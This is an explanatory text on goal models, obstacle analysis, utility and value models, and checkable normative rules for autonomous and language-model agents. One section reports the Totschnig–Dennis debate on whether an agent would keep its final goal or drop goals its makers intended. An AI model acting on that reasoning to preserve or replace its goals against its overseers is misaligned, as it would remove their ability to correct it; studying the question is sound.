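A long list of obstacles is of little use unless engineers know which ones matter. Van Lamsweerde and Letier left this question out of their paper. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde addressed it by giving each goal two numbers. The required degree of satisfaction is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the goal (95% for the ambulance standard). The estimated probability of satisfaction is the probability of meeting it given the obstacles, calculated from the model. They measure severity by subtracting the estimated probability from the required one. Only cases in which the goal's condition C arises count, so a night with no incidents doesn't improve an ambulance service's score.

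Suppose, with invented figures, that the service allocates an ambulance within one minute in 98% of cases, and that an allocated ambulance arrives within 13 more minutes in 96%. If the two subgoals are independent, the estimate for the parent goal is their product:

0.98 × 0.96 = 0.9408

The estimate is about 94%, so the service misses the 95% standard even though each subgoal exceeds 95%. Longer chains of subgoals lower the estimate further.

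The multiplication rule makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that the subgoals are statistically independent. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde offer a proof that the subgoals of a complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent, but it shows only that neither subgoal logically determines the other, which is a weaker condition. A snowstorm could cause a surge in calls and block the roads at the same time. In the invented example, if every late allocation also led to a slow drive, the failures would overlap and the service would succeed in 96% of cases. The second assumption is that missing any subgoal means missing the whole goal. But if the service allocates an ambulance after two minutes and the drive takes only six, the ambulance still arrives well within 14. An estimate just below the standard is therefore a reason to look more closely, but doesn't prove that the service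 will miss it.

The published ambulance calculation starts from the leaves of the obstacle tree. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde suppose that 20% of mobilized ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, that the GPS fails in 10%, and that 95% of crews with both problems get lost. The probability of getting lost is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 1.9%. With traffic jams at 2% and breakdowns at 0.5%, they calculate that a mobilized ambulance arrives late in about 4.3% of cases. They combine this with the estimates for allocation and mobilization to get 92.8% for the 14-minute goal, 2.2 points short of the 95% standard. None of the three problems alone would push the service below the standard, but any two would, and getting lost and traffic jams are the worst pair.

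This example shows how several small risks can add up to a missed target. The input figures are illustrative, so the result doesn't measure how well any real ambulance service performs.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the method more fully on a planned carpooling service that matches drivers with passengers. Their model had 39 goals and 63 leaf obstacles, and the main goal was to serve 95% of ride requests. They estimated that the service would serve only 28%. This isn't a forecast, because the design was idealized and had no countermeasures, and the probabilities came from the carpooling experience of the researchers and their colleagues. The ranking of the obstacles is more informative. Any one of six obstacles was enough by itself to take the service below its target. The worst was a driver getting lost, which ranked above traffic jams even though its estimated probability was lower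 (6% against 10%). A lost driver can miss both the pickup and the destination, so the chance of success falls to 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%. In the model, a traffic jam affects only one of the two journeys. Engineers who ranked the obstacles by probability alone would have tackled traffic jams before lost drivers.

### Choosing a resolution

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list ways for engineers to eliminate an obstacle (the first five rows below), make it rarer (the sixth), or tolerate it (the last three).

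| Tactic | What the engineers do | Ambulance example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Refine the parent goal in a different way | Allocate ambulances only within their own district, where crews know the streets |
| Agent substitution | Give the goal to a different agent | Let crews choose which ambulance to take |
| Obstacle prevention | Add a goal to avoid the obstacle | Let no ambulance leave without an order |
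| Goal deidealization | Weaken the goal so that it allows for the obstacle | Require arrival only if the ambulance doesn't break down |
| Domain transformation | Change the facts that make the obstacle possible | Remove the address from printed orders and show it only inside the allocated ambulance |
| Obstacle reduction | Make the obstacle less frequent | Reward crews for following orders |
| Goal restoration | Add a goal to recover afterwards | Send another ambulance if the first gets lost |
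| Obstacle mitigation | Limit the consequences | Have a crew that takes the wrong ambulance report it by radio |
| Do nothing | Accept the obstacle | Suitable only for minor obstacles |

Mitigation can be weak or strong. Weak mitigation achieves a lesser version of the goal. For example, a participant who can't attend a meeting at least sends an apology. Strong mitigation achieves the larger purpose even though the subgoal fails. If water floods a mine faster than the pumps can remove it, an alarm can still warn the miners in time to get out.

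Deidealization, which van Lamsweerde counts among the most frequently used tactics, deserves particular attention from users because it makes a goal easier to meet by requiring less. An ambulance service can meet the weakened goal in the table while a patient waits beside a broken-down ambulance. In KAOS, engineers have to carry the change through the rest of the graph, which usually means weakening the higher-level goals too. A reader can then see that the system as a whole is required to do less.

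Any way of resolving an obstacle can create new problems. Taking the address off printed orders stops crews from answering a call in the wrong vehicle, but it makes the service depend on the terminals in the ambulances. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this risky if terminals often break down. They therefore repeat the analysis on the new goals until the remaining obstacles are acceptable. Engineers may also leave a tolerable obstacle for the running system to detect and handle.

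These examples come from London's computerized ambulance dispatch system, which broke down twice in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report and generated obstacles to them. Their list covered the problems that occurred in the two failures, along with many that could have occurred but didn't. One obstacle was that a crew might take a different ambulance from the one the system had allocated, and they trace many of the reported failures to the system's poor handling of this. The ambulance service had originally allocated ambulances by district, abandoned this in the system that failed, and brought it back in the replacement.

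This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers worked from a report on what had gone wrong. They knew which failures a good list should contain, and some of the goals came from the same report. In their work on the meeting scheduler, which is a slightly better test, they generated all 17 obstacles that another researcher had found informally, and about a dozen more. But neither case shows that using the method before a system is built leads to fewer failures.

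### What obstacle analysis misses

Engineers can derive obstacles only from facts they know. Van Lamsweerde and Letier show this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is that a plane moving on the runway can use reverse thrust to slow down. The designers split it in two:

- MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning (an assumption)
- WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled (a requirement on the software)

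The assumption fails if the wheels aren't out or are blocked, or if the plane is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). An engineer can derive the aquaplaning obstacle in one step, but only if they already know that wheels may not turn during aquaplaning.

As a partial safeguard against missed obstacles, the engineer writes down a leftover case in which the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles occurs. Here the plane is moving and its wheels are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning, yet they aren't turning. If the known facts don't rule this case out, the list may be incomplete, and the engineer should ask an expert what else could stop the wheels. But the check can fail if the assumed facts are wrong. If the designers wrongly believed that wheels always turn on a runway when they are out and unblocked, the leftover case would seem impossible, and they would declare the list complete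 without including aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier accept that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain.

A second gap would remain even if the designers knew all the facts, because an obstacle is by definition a threat to a stated goal. The designers of the box-moving robot may know that route A dirties the rug. But if delivery is the only goal, the dirt fails the first test for an obstacle, because it doesn't stop the box from arriving, and so it never appears in the tree. Likewise, an ambulance that knocks down a cyclist and still arrives in 12 minutes has met every goal in the example above.

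When somebody adds the goal "once the robot starts, the rug stays clean", the same fact about route A produces an obstacle, which the engineer can resolve by, for instance, choosing route C or taking up the rug. Obstacle analysis is therefore good at protecting things that people have thought to mention. KAOS gives engineers some help in thinking of them, since it sorts goals into categories such as safety, security and accuracy, which can serve as a checklist. Engineers can also write goals for human values such as privacy. But when they see "safety" on a checklist, they may well think of the cyclist and not of the rug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises the difficulty that nobody can list everything a robot might damage, and this applies to goal models as much as to reward functions.

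### Do goal models suit language-model agents?

Two papers from 2026 argue that methods like KAOS don't suit agents built on language models. One of them, *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026), gives three reasons. Goal-oriented methods assume that agents behave consistently, but language-model agents are probabilistic. The methods also treat obstacles as exceptions, when rules about what these agents must not do should be primary constraints. Finally, the methods produce specifications for code, although developers configure these agents with prompts. The paper concludes that engineers should "adapt, not adopt" the older methods.

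Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, add that KAOS and a related method, Tropos, assume that agents pursue explicit goals through deliberate plans, using reasoning that an engineer has written by hand. They interviewed 36 practitioners who build agents and found that teams scope a need, build the agent, watch what it does and then revise the requirements, instead of settling them at the start. Over time, the requirements become a set of criteria for judging the agent's behaviour.

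The first two of Yu and Zhao's reasons seem overstated. KAOS has always covered people, who don't behave consistently, and van Lamsweerde and Letier designed obstacle analysis to deal with unexpected behaviour by agents of all kinds. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's goals need to hold only in a stated share of cases. KAOS also includes Avoid goals as a basic type, so an engineer can put a prohibition at the top of the graph.

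A stronger objection is that nobody has a good set of domain properties for a language model. An engineer can derive "the crew doesn't respond" from a known fact about ambulances, but there is no comparable list of conditions that a model must meet to follow an instruction, so engineers have little to derive obstacles from. Estimates are also harder to reuse, because a failure rate measured with one prompt or model version may not hold for the next. Cannavale and colleagues' findings are consistent with this objection, since their teams learned what an agent would do by watching it. But the findings come from interviews about how teams work now, and they aren't evidence that this approach produces more reliable agents than starting from a goal model would.

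The distinction between requirements and assumptions offers a partial answer. A requirement is supposed to be something the software can guarantee. "The model never sends an email without approval" looks like a requirement, since the model is part of the software, but a prompt can't guarantee it. Engineers could treat the model as they treat an ambulance crew, as an agent whose good behaviour they assume, and assign the requirement to ordinary code that blocks any unapproved email. Nowaczyk's design, in which surrounding software checks the model's proposals, fits this division well.

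Researchers have proposed several adaptations. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) blames the absence of goal-oriented methods from modern agent systems on a lack of adaptation, which implies that the methods could still be useful. Yu and Zhao's own proposal began with an agent that helped bank managers review staff performance. When a manager asked why one region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent listed more figures and didn't explain the cause. Their method has designers write down five things:

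- the questions the agent should handle
- the causes it should trace
- the data it may use
- when it should interpret and when it should recommend
- what it must not do

The designers then turn these into the agent's prompt. Yu and Zhao tried this in a pilot at a commercial bank and describe their observations as hypotheses that still need testing. The prohibitions in the prompt are instructions, so the model may fail to follow them.

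*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) adapts i* instead. Its actors include the user, the agent, the company that provides the language model, the providers of tools, and an operator who depends on the agent for security, cost control and compliance. The agent in turn depends on the model provider for its reasoning, so a change at a company users have no dealings with can make the agent less reliable. The i* model shows this dependency, which users may overlook. The paper also refines goals in the usual way, dividing "execute a tool" into four subgoals: parse the call, validate its parameters, carry out the action and return the result. Ordinary code can handle at least the parsing and validation, so engineers can treat these as requirements in the full sense.

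The adaptation in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) deals most directly with the missing domain properties. It covers machine-learning systems more generally, using the example of software that detects pedestrians for a vehicle. Engineers begin with cases that the trained system got wrong and work back to the condition that explains them. Bad weather is one obstacle, because it undermines the assumption that pedestrians are visible. Another is that a pedestrian, such as a child, may be too small for the system to detect even in clear weather. Engineers can respond by adding children to the training data, revising the assumption about whom the system can detect, or making the vehicle brake when the system is unsure.

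In this approach, engineers learn from observed failures what they could not have known in advance, much as in the build-and-observe cycle that Cannavale and colleagues describe. However, they can list an obstacle only after someone has seen the system fail, and failures to detect pedestrians should occur in a test. The approach also has the second gap, since engineers recognize a missed child as a failure only because detecting pedestrians was already a goal.

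## How value models rank outcomes, and how they relate to goals

The goal of delivering the box can't be used to rank the box-moving robot's three routes, because the box arrives on all of them. A value model can rank them if, for example, the designer subtracts 1 point for each step and 5 points for a dirtied rug or a moved vase.

| Route | Cost of steps | Cost of side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
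| A | 6 | 5 (rug) | 11 |
| B | 8 | 5 (vase) | 13 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Utility here is the negative of the total cost, so the robot takes route C. Route A's total is 6 plus the cost of dirtying the rug, so the robot would take A if that cost were less than 4. The owner of a new rug and the owner of a worn-out one can therefore use the same robot with the same goal and get different routes by changing only the cost of a dirty rug.

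### Expected utility and adding up attributes

The table assumes that the robot knows what will happen on each route. More often it knows only how likely the various results are. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, give the standard rule for this case. If c is one complete way that events could unfold under plan P, the expected utility of the plan is

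EU(P) = Σ_c U(c) · Pr(c | P)

For each plan, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible course of events by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the highest total. If the box dirties the rug on only half of the trips along route A, the expected cost of A is 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5, and A ranks above C.

This calculation needs more than a ranking. An owner may rank a clean rug above a dirty one and a dirty one above a ruined one, but a robot deciding whether to risk ruining the rug also needs a measure of how much worse a ruined rug is than a dirty one. Decision theorists measure these differences by asking about gambles. They might set the utility of a clean rug at 1 and of a ruined rug at 0, then ask the owner to compare having a dirty rug for certain with a gamble that leaves the rug either clean or ruined. If she finds the two equally good when the chance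 of a clean rug is 90%, a dirty rug has a utility of 0.9.

Outcomes usually have many attributes, and the simplest way to combine them is to add:

u(a) = Σ_i k_i · u_i(a_i)

Here a_i is the level of attribute i, u_i is the utility of that level taken by itself, and k_i is the attribute's weight. The table of routes is a sum of this kind. The additive form is correct only if the attributes are additively independent, which means that preferences between gambles depend on the chances of each attribute separately and not on which levels occur together. A designer could test this by offering the owner two gambles on a fair coin:

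- Heads, the robot dirties the rug and moves the vase. Tails, it does neither.
- Heads, it only dirties the rug. Tails, it only moves the vase.

Each mishap has a 50% chance in both gambles, so with the charges above, both have an expected total charge of 5. But an owner who would tolerate one mishap but be furious about two would prefer the second gamble, and no pair of weights in a simple sum can represent that preference. Haddawy and Hanks describe a weaker condition, mutual utility independence, under which her attitude to gambles on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the others. The formula then includes terms that multiply attributes together, which allow it to represent her preference.

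Sometimes it is easier to redefine the attributes. If a truck has to be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., either one without the other is nearly useless, so Haddawy and Hanks treat the pair as a single goal. They also warn against confusing independence between preferences with probabilistic independence. If the only road to a depot is muddy, a truck may have no way to arrive both on time and clean, but its owner can still care about punctuality and cleanliness independently.

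### What goals mean in terms of preferences

The simplest way to turn a goal into utilities is to give 1 to every outcome that meets it and 0 to every other. Haddawy and Hanks report that such two-level functions are the only ones for which a plan with a better chance of reaching the goal always has a higher expected utility. So an agent that maximises its chance of success behaves as if nothing else mattered. If route A delivered the box 99% of the time and route C 98%, the agent would take A even if that meant crossing an heirloom rug.

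Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, reject this reading with the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel. Some of them are worse than some outcomes without bananas. Their own definition therefore compares only outcomes that are otherwise alike. Let γ be a condition, ¬γ its absence, and β a description of everything else. Then γ is a goal if, for every β that allows the comparison,

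(γ, β) ⪰ (¬γ, β)

where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". Under this definition, the owner can prefer an undelivered box and a clean rug to a delivered box and a ruined rug. Delivery is still her goal, as long as she never prefers non-delivery when the rug is in the same state either way.

A set of goals in this sense gives only a partial order, which is a ranking with gaps. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it meets every goal the other meets and the two are the same in everything the goals don't cover. If the owner adds "the rug stays clean" and "the vase stays put" to the goal of delivery, route C meets all three goals, while A and B each miss one. C still doesn't rank above A, because the routes differ in length and no goal covers length. If the routes were equally long, C would rank above both, but A and B would remain unranked against each other. Wellman and Doyle conclude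 that goals can't be the sole basis for rational action.

They also show that a condition can be a goal under one description of the world and not under another. Someone may prefer to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and prefer not to wear it otherwise. If the description lists "raincoat" and "rain" as separate attributes, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. But if the attributes are chosen so that the coat can vary only when it is raining, wearing it becomes a goal. The remedy is to state a more basic goal ("I am dry") or to make the goal conditional on rain.

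The parts of a goal are not always goals themselves. A homeowner may want an old lock removed and a new one fitted, but she doesn't want only the old lock removed. A goal model would list both steps as subgoals, and an agent that earned credit for each separately might leave her with a door that doesn't lock.

### Deadlines, partial success and what translation loses

Haddawy and Hanks look for a middle way by keeping the goals visible inside the utility function and allowing the agent to meet each one to a degree:

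U(c) = Σ_i k_i · U_Gi(c) + k_R · U_R(c)

U_Gi measures how well the course of events c meets goal i, and U_R covers resources such as fuel, time and money. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the agent will trade one goal for another, or a goal for resources.

Each goal has separate parts for what the agent should achieve and when. In one example, tomato deliveries to a warehouse are equally useful at any time from 8 a.m. to noon, then become steadily less useful until midnight. Haddawy and Hanks give each hourly point from 8 a.m. to noon a weight of 1/10, and the later ones weights that fall from 12/156 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. The agent multiplies the utility of each delivery by the weight for its hour and adds up the results. Goals without quantities can also be met to different degrees. If the goal is to put a block on top of something red, success might have a utility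 of 1, putting it on something of another colour 0.7, and leaving it on the table 0.

The additive form fails again if the warehouse needs only 100 tons, because how useful an evening delivery is then depends on how much arrived earlier. Haddawy and Hanks fix this by counting only the first 100 tons delivered.

Converting utilities into goals, or goals into utilities, loses something. To turn utilities into a goal, a designer has to set a threshold, such as "a total cost of at most 12". Routes A and C both meet it, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer C. Turning goals into utilities loses the agent's commitment. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that adopting a goal both expresses a preference and commits the agent to pursuing it, and that their account covers only the preference. A utility function has no counterpart to Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal, so an agent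 that only maximises utility switches plans whenever another plan scores higher.

Goals also help a planner search by identifying the relevant facts and providing a test for when to stop. Haddawy and Hanks explain that a planner with an arbitrary utility function may have to build complete plans and compare them in pairs, with no guidance on how to improve a poor one. This may be why goals without utilities stayed popular for so long. Of 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences between 1992 and 1996, 55 defined success only as reaching the goal. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) later described a field of decision-theoretic planning, in which planners sought high expected utility instead of guaranteed success. Designers have good reason to keep both, using goals to organise the search and utilities to choose among the plans it finds.

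### Choosing plans by human values

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a belief-desire-intention agent that uses human values to choose between plans that would achieve the same goal. In the paper's example, a care robot has to serve a meal to an elderly person. The programmer annotates the plans with their effects on four values, including "desire", which means giving the user the meal they want.

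| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

Two of the figures for local pizza are averages over good weather, when one can walk to the shop, and bad weather, when one has to drive.

For each value v, the agent keeps a target T(v) and a current level of satisfaction S(v). It looks for the plan that makes the following sum as small as possible, with S(v) taken after the plan's effects:

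Σ_v sal(v) · (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

The factor sal(v), for salience, is the importance of the value to the current goal. The shortfall is squared, so a shortfall of 40 counts four times as much as a shortfall of 20. A value that has reached its target adds nothing. Satisfaction also decays over time, so a neglected value gradually becomes more urgent. The ranking of meals can therefore change from day to day while the user's values stay the same, much as someone who is trying to lose weight may still eat cake on a birthday.

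When the four values are equally important, the agent chooses the frozen meal. When wealth overrides everything else, it chooses toast. Cranefield and colleagues also report that it chose local pizza in a case with equal saliences, targets of 100, and current levels of 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The published formula doesn't give that result, because desire is already above its target and so doesn't count, and the frozen meal does better than the pizza on the other three values. The mistake may be confined to the printed example, but a user who saw only the recommendation could not have noticed it.

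Someone also has to specify how much each situation promotes each value. In *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, Zurek and Mokkas (2021) first had designers declare, without numbers, which situations promote a value more than others. They found this impractical because the orderings can greatly outnumber the values, actions and situations. Their revised model gives each situation a number between 0 and 1 for each value, adjusted by a weight that can change with the level. For a mobile device user, for example, changes in battery charge hardly matter above 45%, but below that the battery's contribution falls steeply.

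The formula a + b − ab combines two adjusted levels, a and b. Staying at home scores 0.5 for productivity and 0.4 for saving money, for a combined 0.7. Going to a party scores 0.6 for fun and 0.4 for seeing friends, for a combined 0.76, so the agent goes to the party. If saving money scored 0.53 instead of 0.4, staying at home would score 0.765 and the agent would stay at home.

In Zurek and Mokkas's model, values also produce goals. An abstract goal is a set of minimum levels for certain values, and the agent looks for a situation that reaches them all. In their example, John is thirsty in a bar and has minimum levels for happiness and frugality. Staying thirsty would give him too little happiness and drinking two lagers too little frugality, so drinking one lager becomes his concrete goal. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, instead expresses each value as a permanent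 goal that the agent meets to a degree. Unlike goals in the GOAL language, such a goal remains after the agent has achieved it, so it would suit keeping a clean rug clean.

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) arranges values in taxonomies that connect an abstract value, such as fairness, to properties a computer can check. In a mutual-aid community, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That definition would be wrong for a community that supports older people, many of whom need help but can't volunteer. Fairness there might mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Two systems can therefore give "fairness" the same weight and still rank outcomes differently.

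Researchers haven't settled how values and goals fit together. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 articles. Of the articles that represented values explicitly, most treated them as objects that an action can promote or demote, and fewer used functions or numbers. Some articles ranked all the values, and others ranked only some. They found it unclear whether many of the agents in these articles have goals or just make one value-guided choice after another and happen to end up in a good state.

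### Whether an agent's goals can stay fixed

In most of these models, a designer sets the goals and the weights, and the agent keeps them. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on the long-term risks of AI have argued that a rational agent would keep its final goal, the one its other goals serve, even if it could change it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument. The agent judges every action by its current final goal, and changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent never chooses to change it. The argument supports both the fear that a superintelligent agent told to make paper clips would turn the whole universe into them and the hope that an agent with a good goal would stay loyal forever.

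Totschnig thinks that both are unfounded, because an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world. He first argues that an agent has to interpret what its goal means. Once an agent told to make paper clips has used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it, it has to decide whether a bent piece of wire that can never hold paper is still a paper clip. Technical definitions don't avoid the problem, since they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given a goal today that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would have to reinterpret the goal or give it up. Defenders of the finality argument can answer that the wording of the goal hasn't changed, but Totschnig replies that fixed wording gives people little control if they can't predict how the agent will interpret it.

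His second argument is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it is supposed to serve. The agent would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, and these might not be the ones its makers intended.

Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, replies in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that in much of AI a goal is something an agent either achieves or doesn't, so the goal might be "enough paper clips" rather than "as many as possible". She agrees that goals may change, but for more mundane reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so it may take an action without foreseeing that this will change its utility function. It may also depart from pure maximisation by settling for a good action it can find quickly, or by preferring a safe option to a risky one with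 higher expected utility. The finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner, which cannot exist.

Totschnig and Dennis disagree more sharply about what values add. For Totschnig, values are the grounds on which an agent accepts or rejects a goal, and the agent arrives at them by itself. Dennis observes that in existing systems values mostly constrain the pursuit of goals, as in a proposed "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target. She can also imagine values being used to select goals. An agent might have "serve humanity" at the top of a hierarchy and "make paper clips" lower down, and drop the lower goal when it judged that there were enough paper clips. She expects Totschnig to object that the top of the hierarchy is still fixed, but she doubts that this makes the agent less than fully autonomous. If people can impose values on such an agent and specify them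 accurately, it could be both autonomous and friendly.

The argument about validity, which Totschnig calls incontrovertible, seems weaker than the argument about meaning. Its conclusion needs the further premise that an agent stops pursuing a goal once it recognises the goal as unjustified. But a historian can understand a moral code thoroughly without being moved by it, and an agent might understand that its goal has no good justification and pursue it anyway. The argument about meaning doesn't need this premise, and it already applies to language-model assistants, which have to interpret goals that users write in ordinary words. An unchanged line in a specification is therefore weak evidence that the agent still pursues what the author meant.

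### Unknown weights and outcomes that resist ranking

One objection to value models is that people don't know their own weights. A complete model requires preferences over all gambles on all possible outcomes, which Haddawy and Hanks call a daunting task. Independence conditions reduce the work, but the remaining questions can still be strange. In one example from Haddawy and Hanks, a decision maker compares a certain delivery of a tenth of a ton of tomatoes in the first minute with a gamble that delivers a tenth of a ton in each of 40 minutes if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Asked what chance of success would make the two equally good, the imagined respondent says 2/41. Few real people could give such an answer and mean it. Zurek and Mokkas leave open whether the numbers they use are easier to obtain than the orderings those numbers replace.

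A precise number can also be a guess, like the charge of 5 for a dirty rug, which somebody made up. C ranks above A whenever the charge is above 4, so a charge of 9 would give the same ranking as 5, but a charge of 3 would reverse it. Designers can guard against false precision by publishing this threshold along with the number, though that doesn't help with attributes nobody listed, such as scratches on the wall.

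A deeper objection is that some outcomes may not be comparable. Decision theory usually assumes that a person either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and Wellman and Doyle build on that assumption. But suppose a user can't choose between an assistant that reads her private letters and saves her an hour a week, and one that does neither. If she were indifferent, saving five more minutes should make her prefer the first. If she still can't choose, she isn't indifferent, and a designer who set an exchange rate between privacy and time would be making it up.

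One reply is to accept a partial order and rank only what the evidence supports. Suppose the owner can say only that a dirty rug counts for somewhere between 2 and 8, and a moved vase for between 3 and 10. Route A then has a total penalty between 8 and 14, B between 11 and 18, and C exactly 10. The robot can discard B, which is worse than C for any weights in those ranges. It can't yet rank A against C, because that depends on whether the rug counts for more than 4. However, a partial order may leave several options unranked against each other, and the robot then needs some other way to choose.

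Another reply is to treat the weights as uncertain and average over them. If every weight for the rug between 2 and 8 is equally likely, the mean is 5, so A has an expected penalty of 11 and the robot chooses C. This choice has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Knowing the true weight would reduce the expected penalty by a third of a unit, so asking the owner is worthwhile only if the question burdens her by less than that. The even spread between 2 and 8 is itself a guess, but it is stated openly, so the owner can challenge it.

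Averaging works when there is a true weight that the robot doesn't know. It seems wrong for the user with the private letters, who may have no such weight. A partial order suits her better, because it leaves both assistants on the list. Researchers have also tried to handle such conflicts without a weighted sum. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney describe a belief-desire-intention agent that resolves conflicts between values by weighing arguments for and against each action. In the related work that Morgan and Wyner review, different audiences can rank the same values differently, and their disagreement counts as a difference in priorities, not an error in logic. Such an agent can present the arguments on each side, but it needs somebody's ranking of the values before it can act.

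## How human values become checkable requirements

People who can't rank their values can often say what an agent must not do. A patient may not know how much safety she would trade for privacy, but she can say she doesn't want a device tracking her outdoors. Some requirements engineers therefore turn human values into rules that software can check, without assigning utility weights to the values. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies.

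### From a conversation to a normative goal

The method begins with interviews and workshops about what the system should do and which principles it affects. For the sensor network, the main principles are privacy and autonomy. Software can't detect autonomy, so the participants choose an observable proxy for it, in this case consent, which the system stores as a setting that specifies what it may monitor.

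The engineers then write a normative goal, which is a goal that also records the human value behind it. Slightly simplified, the entry for consent is:

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Healthcare and data-protection regulations, medical ethics |
| Class | Ethical, legal, social |
| Principle | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Assent or consent |
| Context | The system meets the user |
| Condition | The patient knows the purpose and protocol, and consents to full tracking |
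| Target event | The system has obtained consent to full tracking |
| Definition | Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised |

Because the principle and the proxy have separate rows, a reader can ask whether consent is a good proxy for autonomy. The same graph contains functional goals, such as monitoring vital signs, and adaptation goals, such as adjusting the monitoring when consent changes. The engineers refine all three kinds into tasks, much as they would in KAOS.

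The goal also has a formal definition, and the published one contains what looks like a slip:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

The formula forbids the system to use an unauthorised sensor when consent is full. When consent is partial, the condition on the left is false, so the formula forbids nothing, although the patient most needs the restriction then. The English definition does cover partial consent, so someone has to check the formula against it.

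### Rules with "when", "then", "unless" and "within"

The next step translates goals and tasks into SLEEC, a rule language whose name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this example for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home:

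when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

Capitalised names are events, and names that start with a small letter are measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. "Within" sets a deadline. "Unless" introduces a defeater, a circumstance in which another response replaces the first or, if none is given, the rule doesn't apply.

A rule can have several defeaters. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. A further clause makes it open them after all if the user is highly distressed. The last clause that applies takes priority. Some formalisations had treated "unless" as "or", which fails when a rule has several "unless" clauses. The rule would become "the curtains open, or the user is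 undressed, or the user is highly distressed", so a robot could keep the curtains shut for a highly distressed user and still comply.

Silva Junior and colleagues generate their rules automatically from templates. An achieve goal becomes "when the context event occurs and the condition holds, then the target event". Each task gets four rules:

1. When its trigger occurs and its precondition holds, the system starts the task.
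2. Once the system has started the task, it must be carrying it out within a time limit.
3. If the intended result holds, the system records success, and otherwise it reports failure.
4. When an obstacle event occurs, the system must not carry out the task.

Under the fourth rule, the patient's consent to only partial tracking becomes an obstacle to the task of tracking her outdoors.

### How the checker finds a conflict

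Lawyers, doctors and engineers may each contribute rules that seem reasonable alone but clash when combined. Silva Junior and colleagues use a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC to check for two kinds of clash.

A rule has a vacuous conflict if triggering it leads to a violation in every situation. Suppose one rule tells the system to call a nurse within two minutes of an alarm, and another forbids it to call a nurse for five minutes after an alarm. The system can obey both only if the alarm never goes off. An ordinary consistency test would pass this pair, since a world without alarms breaks neither rule. The test in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) therefore assumes that the trigger occurs. In simplified form, a rule r has a vacuous conflict exactly when

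Rules ∧ Trigger(r)

is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible sequence of events makes it true.

A situational conflict arises only in some feasible situations. If the second rule applied only to patients who had refused outside help, the two rules would clash only for those patients. Designers can easily overlook such a conflict because the system may run for months before the situation comes up.

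The conflict in the body-sensor case is situational. It involves these two rules:

- when StartTrackVitalsOutdoors then PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors within 300 seconds
- when AchievedApplyConsentPartialTrackingProtocol then not PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors

If the outdoor task starts at noon and the patient's new setting takes effect at 12:01, before tracking is under way, the first rule requires tracking by 12:05 and the second forbids it. Silva Junior and colleagues describe a similar case in which tracking has already begun. The new setting makes continued tracking illegitimate, but stopping would leave the monitoring goal unmet, so the controller cannot satisfy both the setting and the goal.

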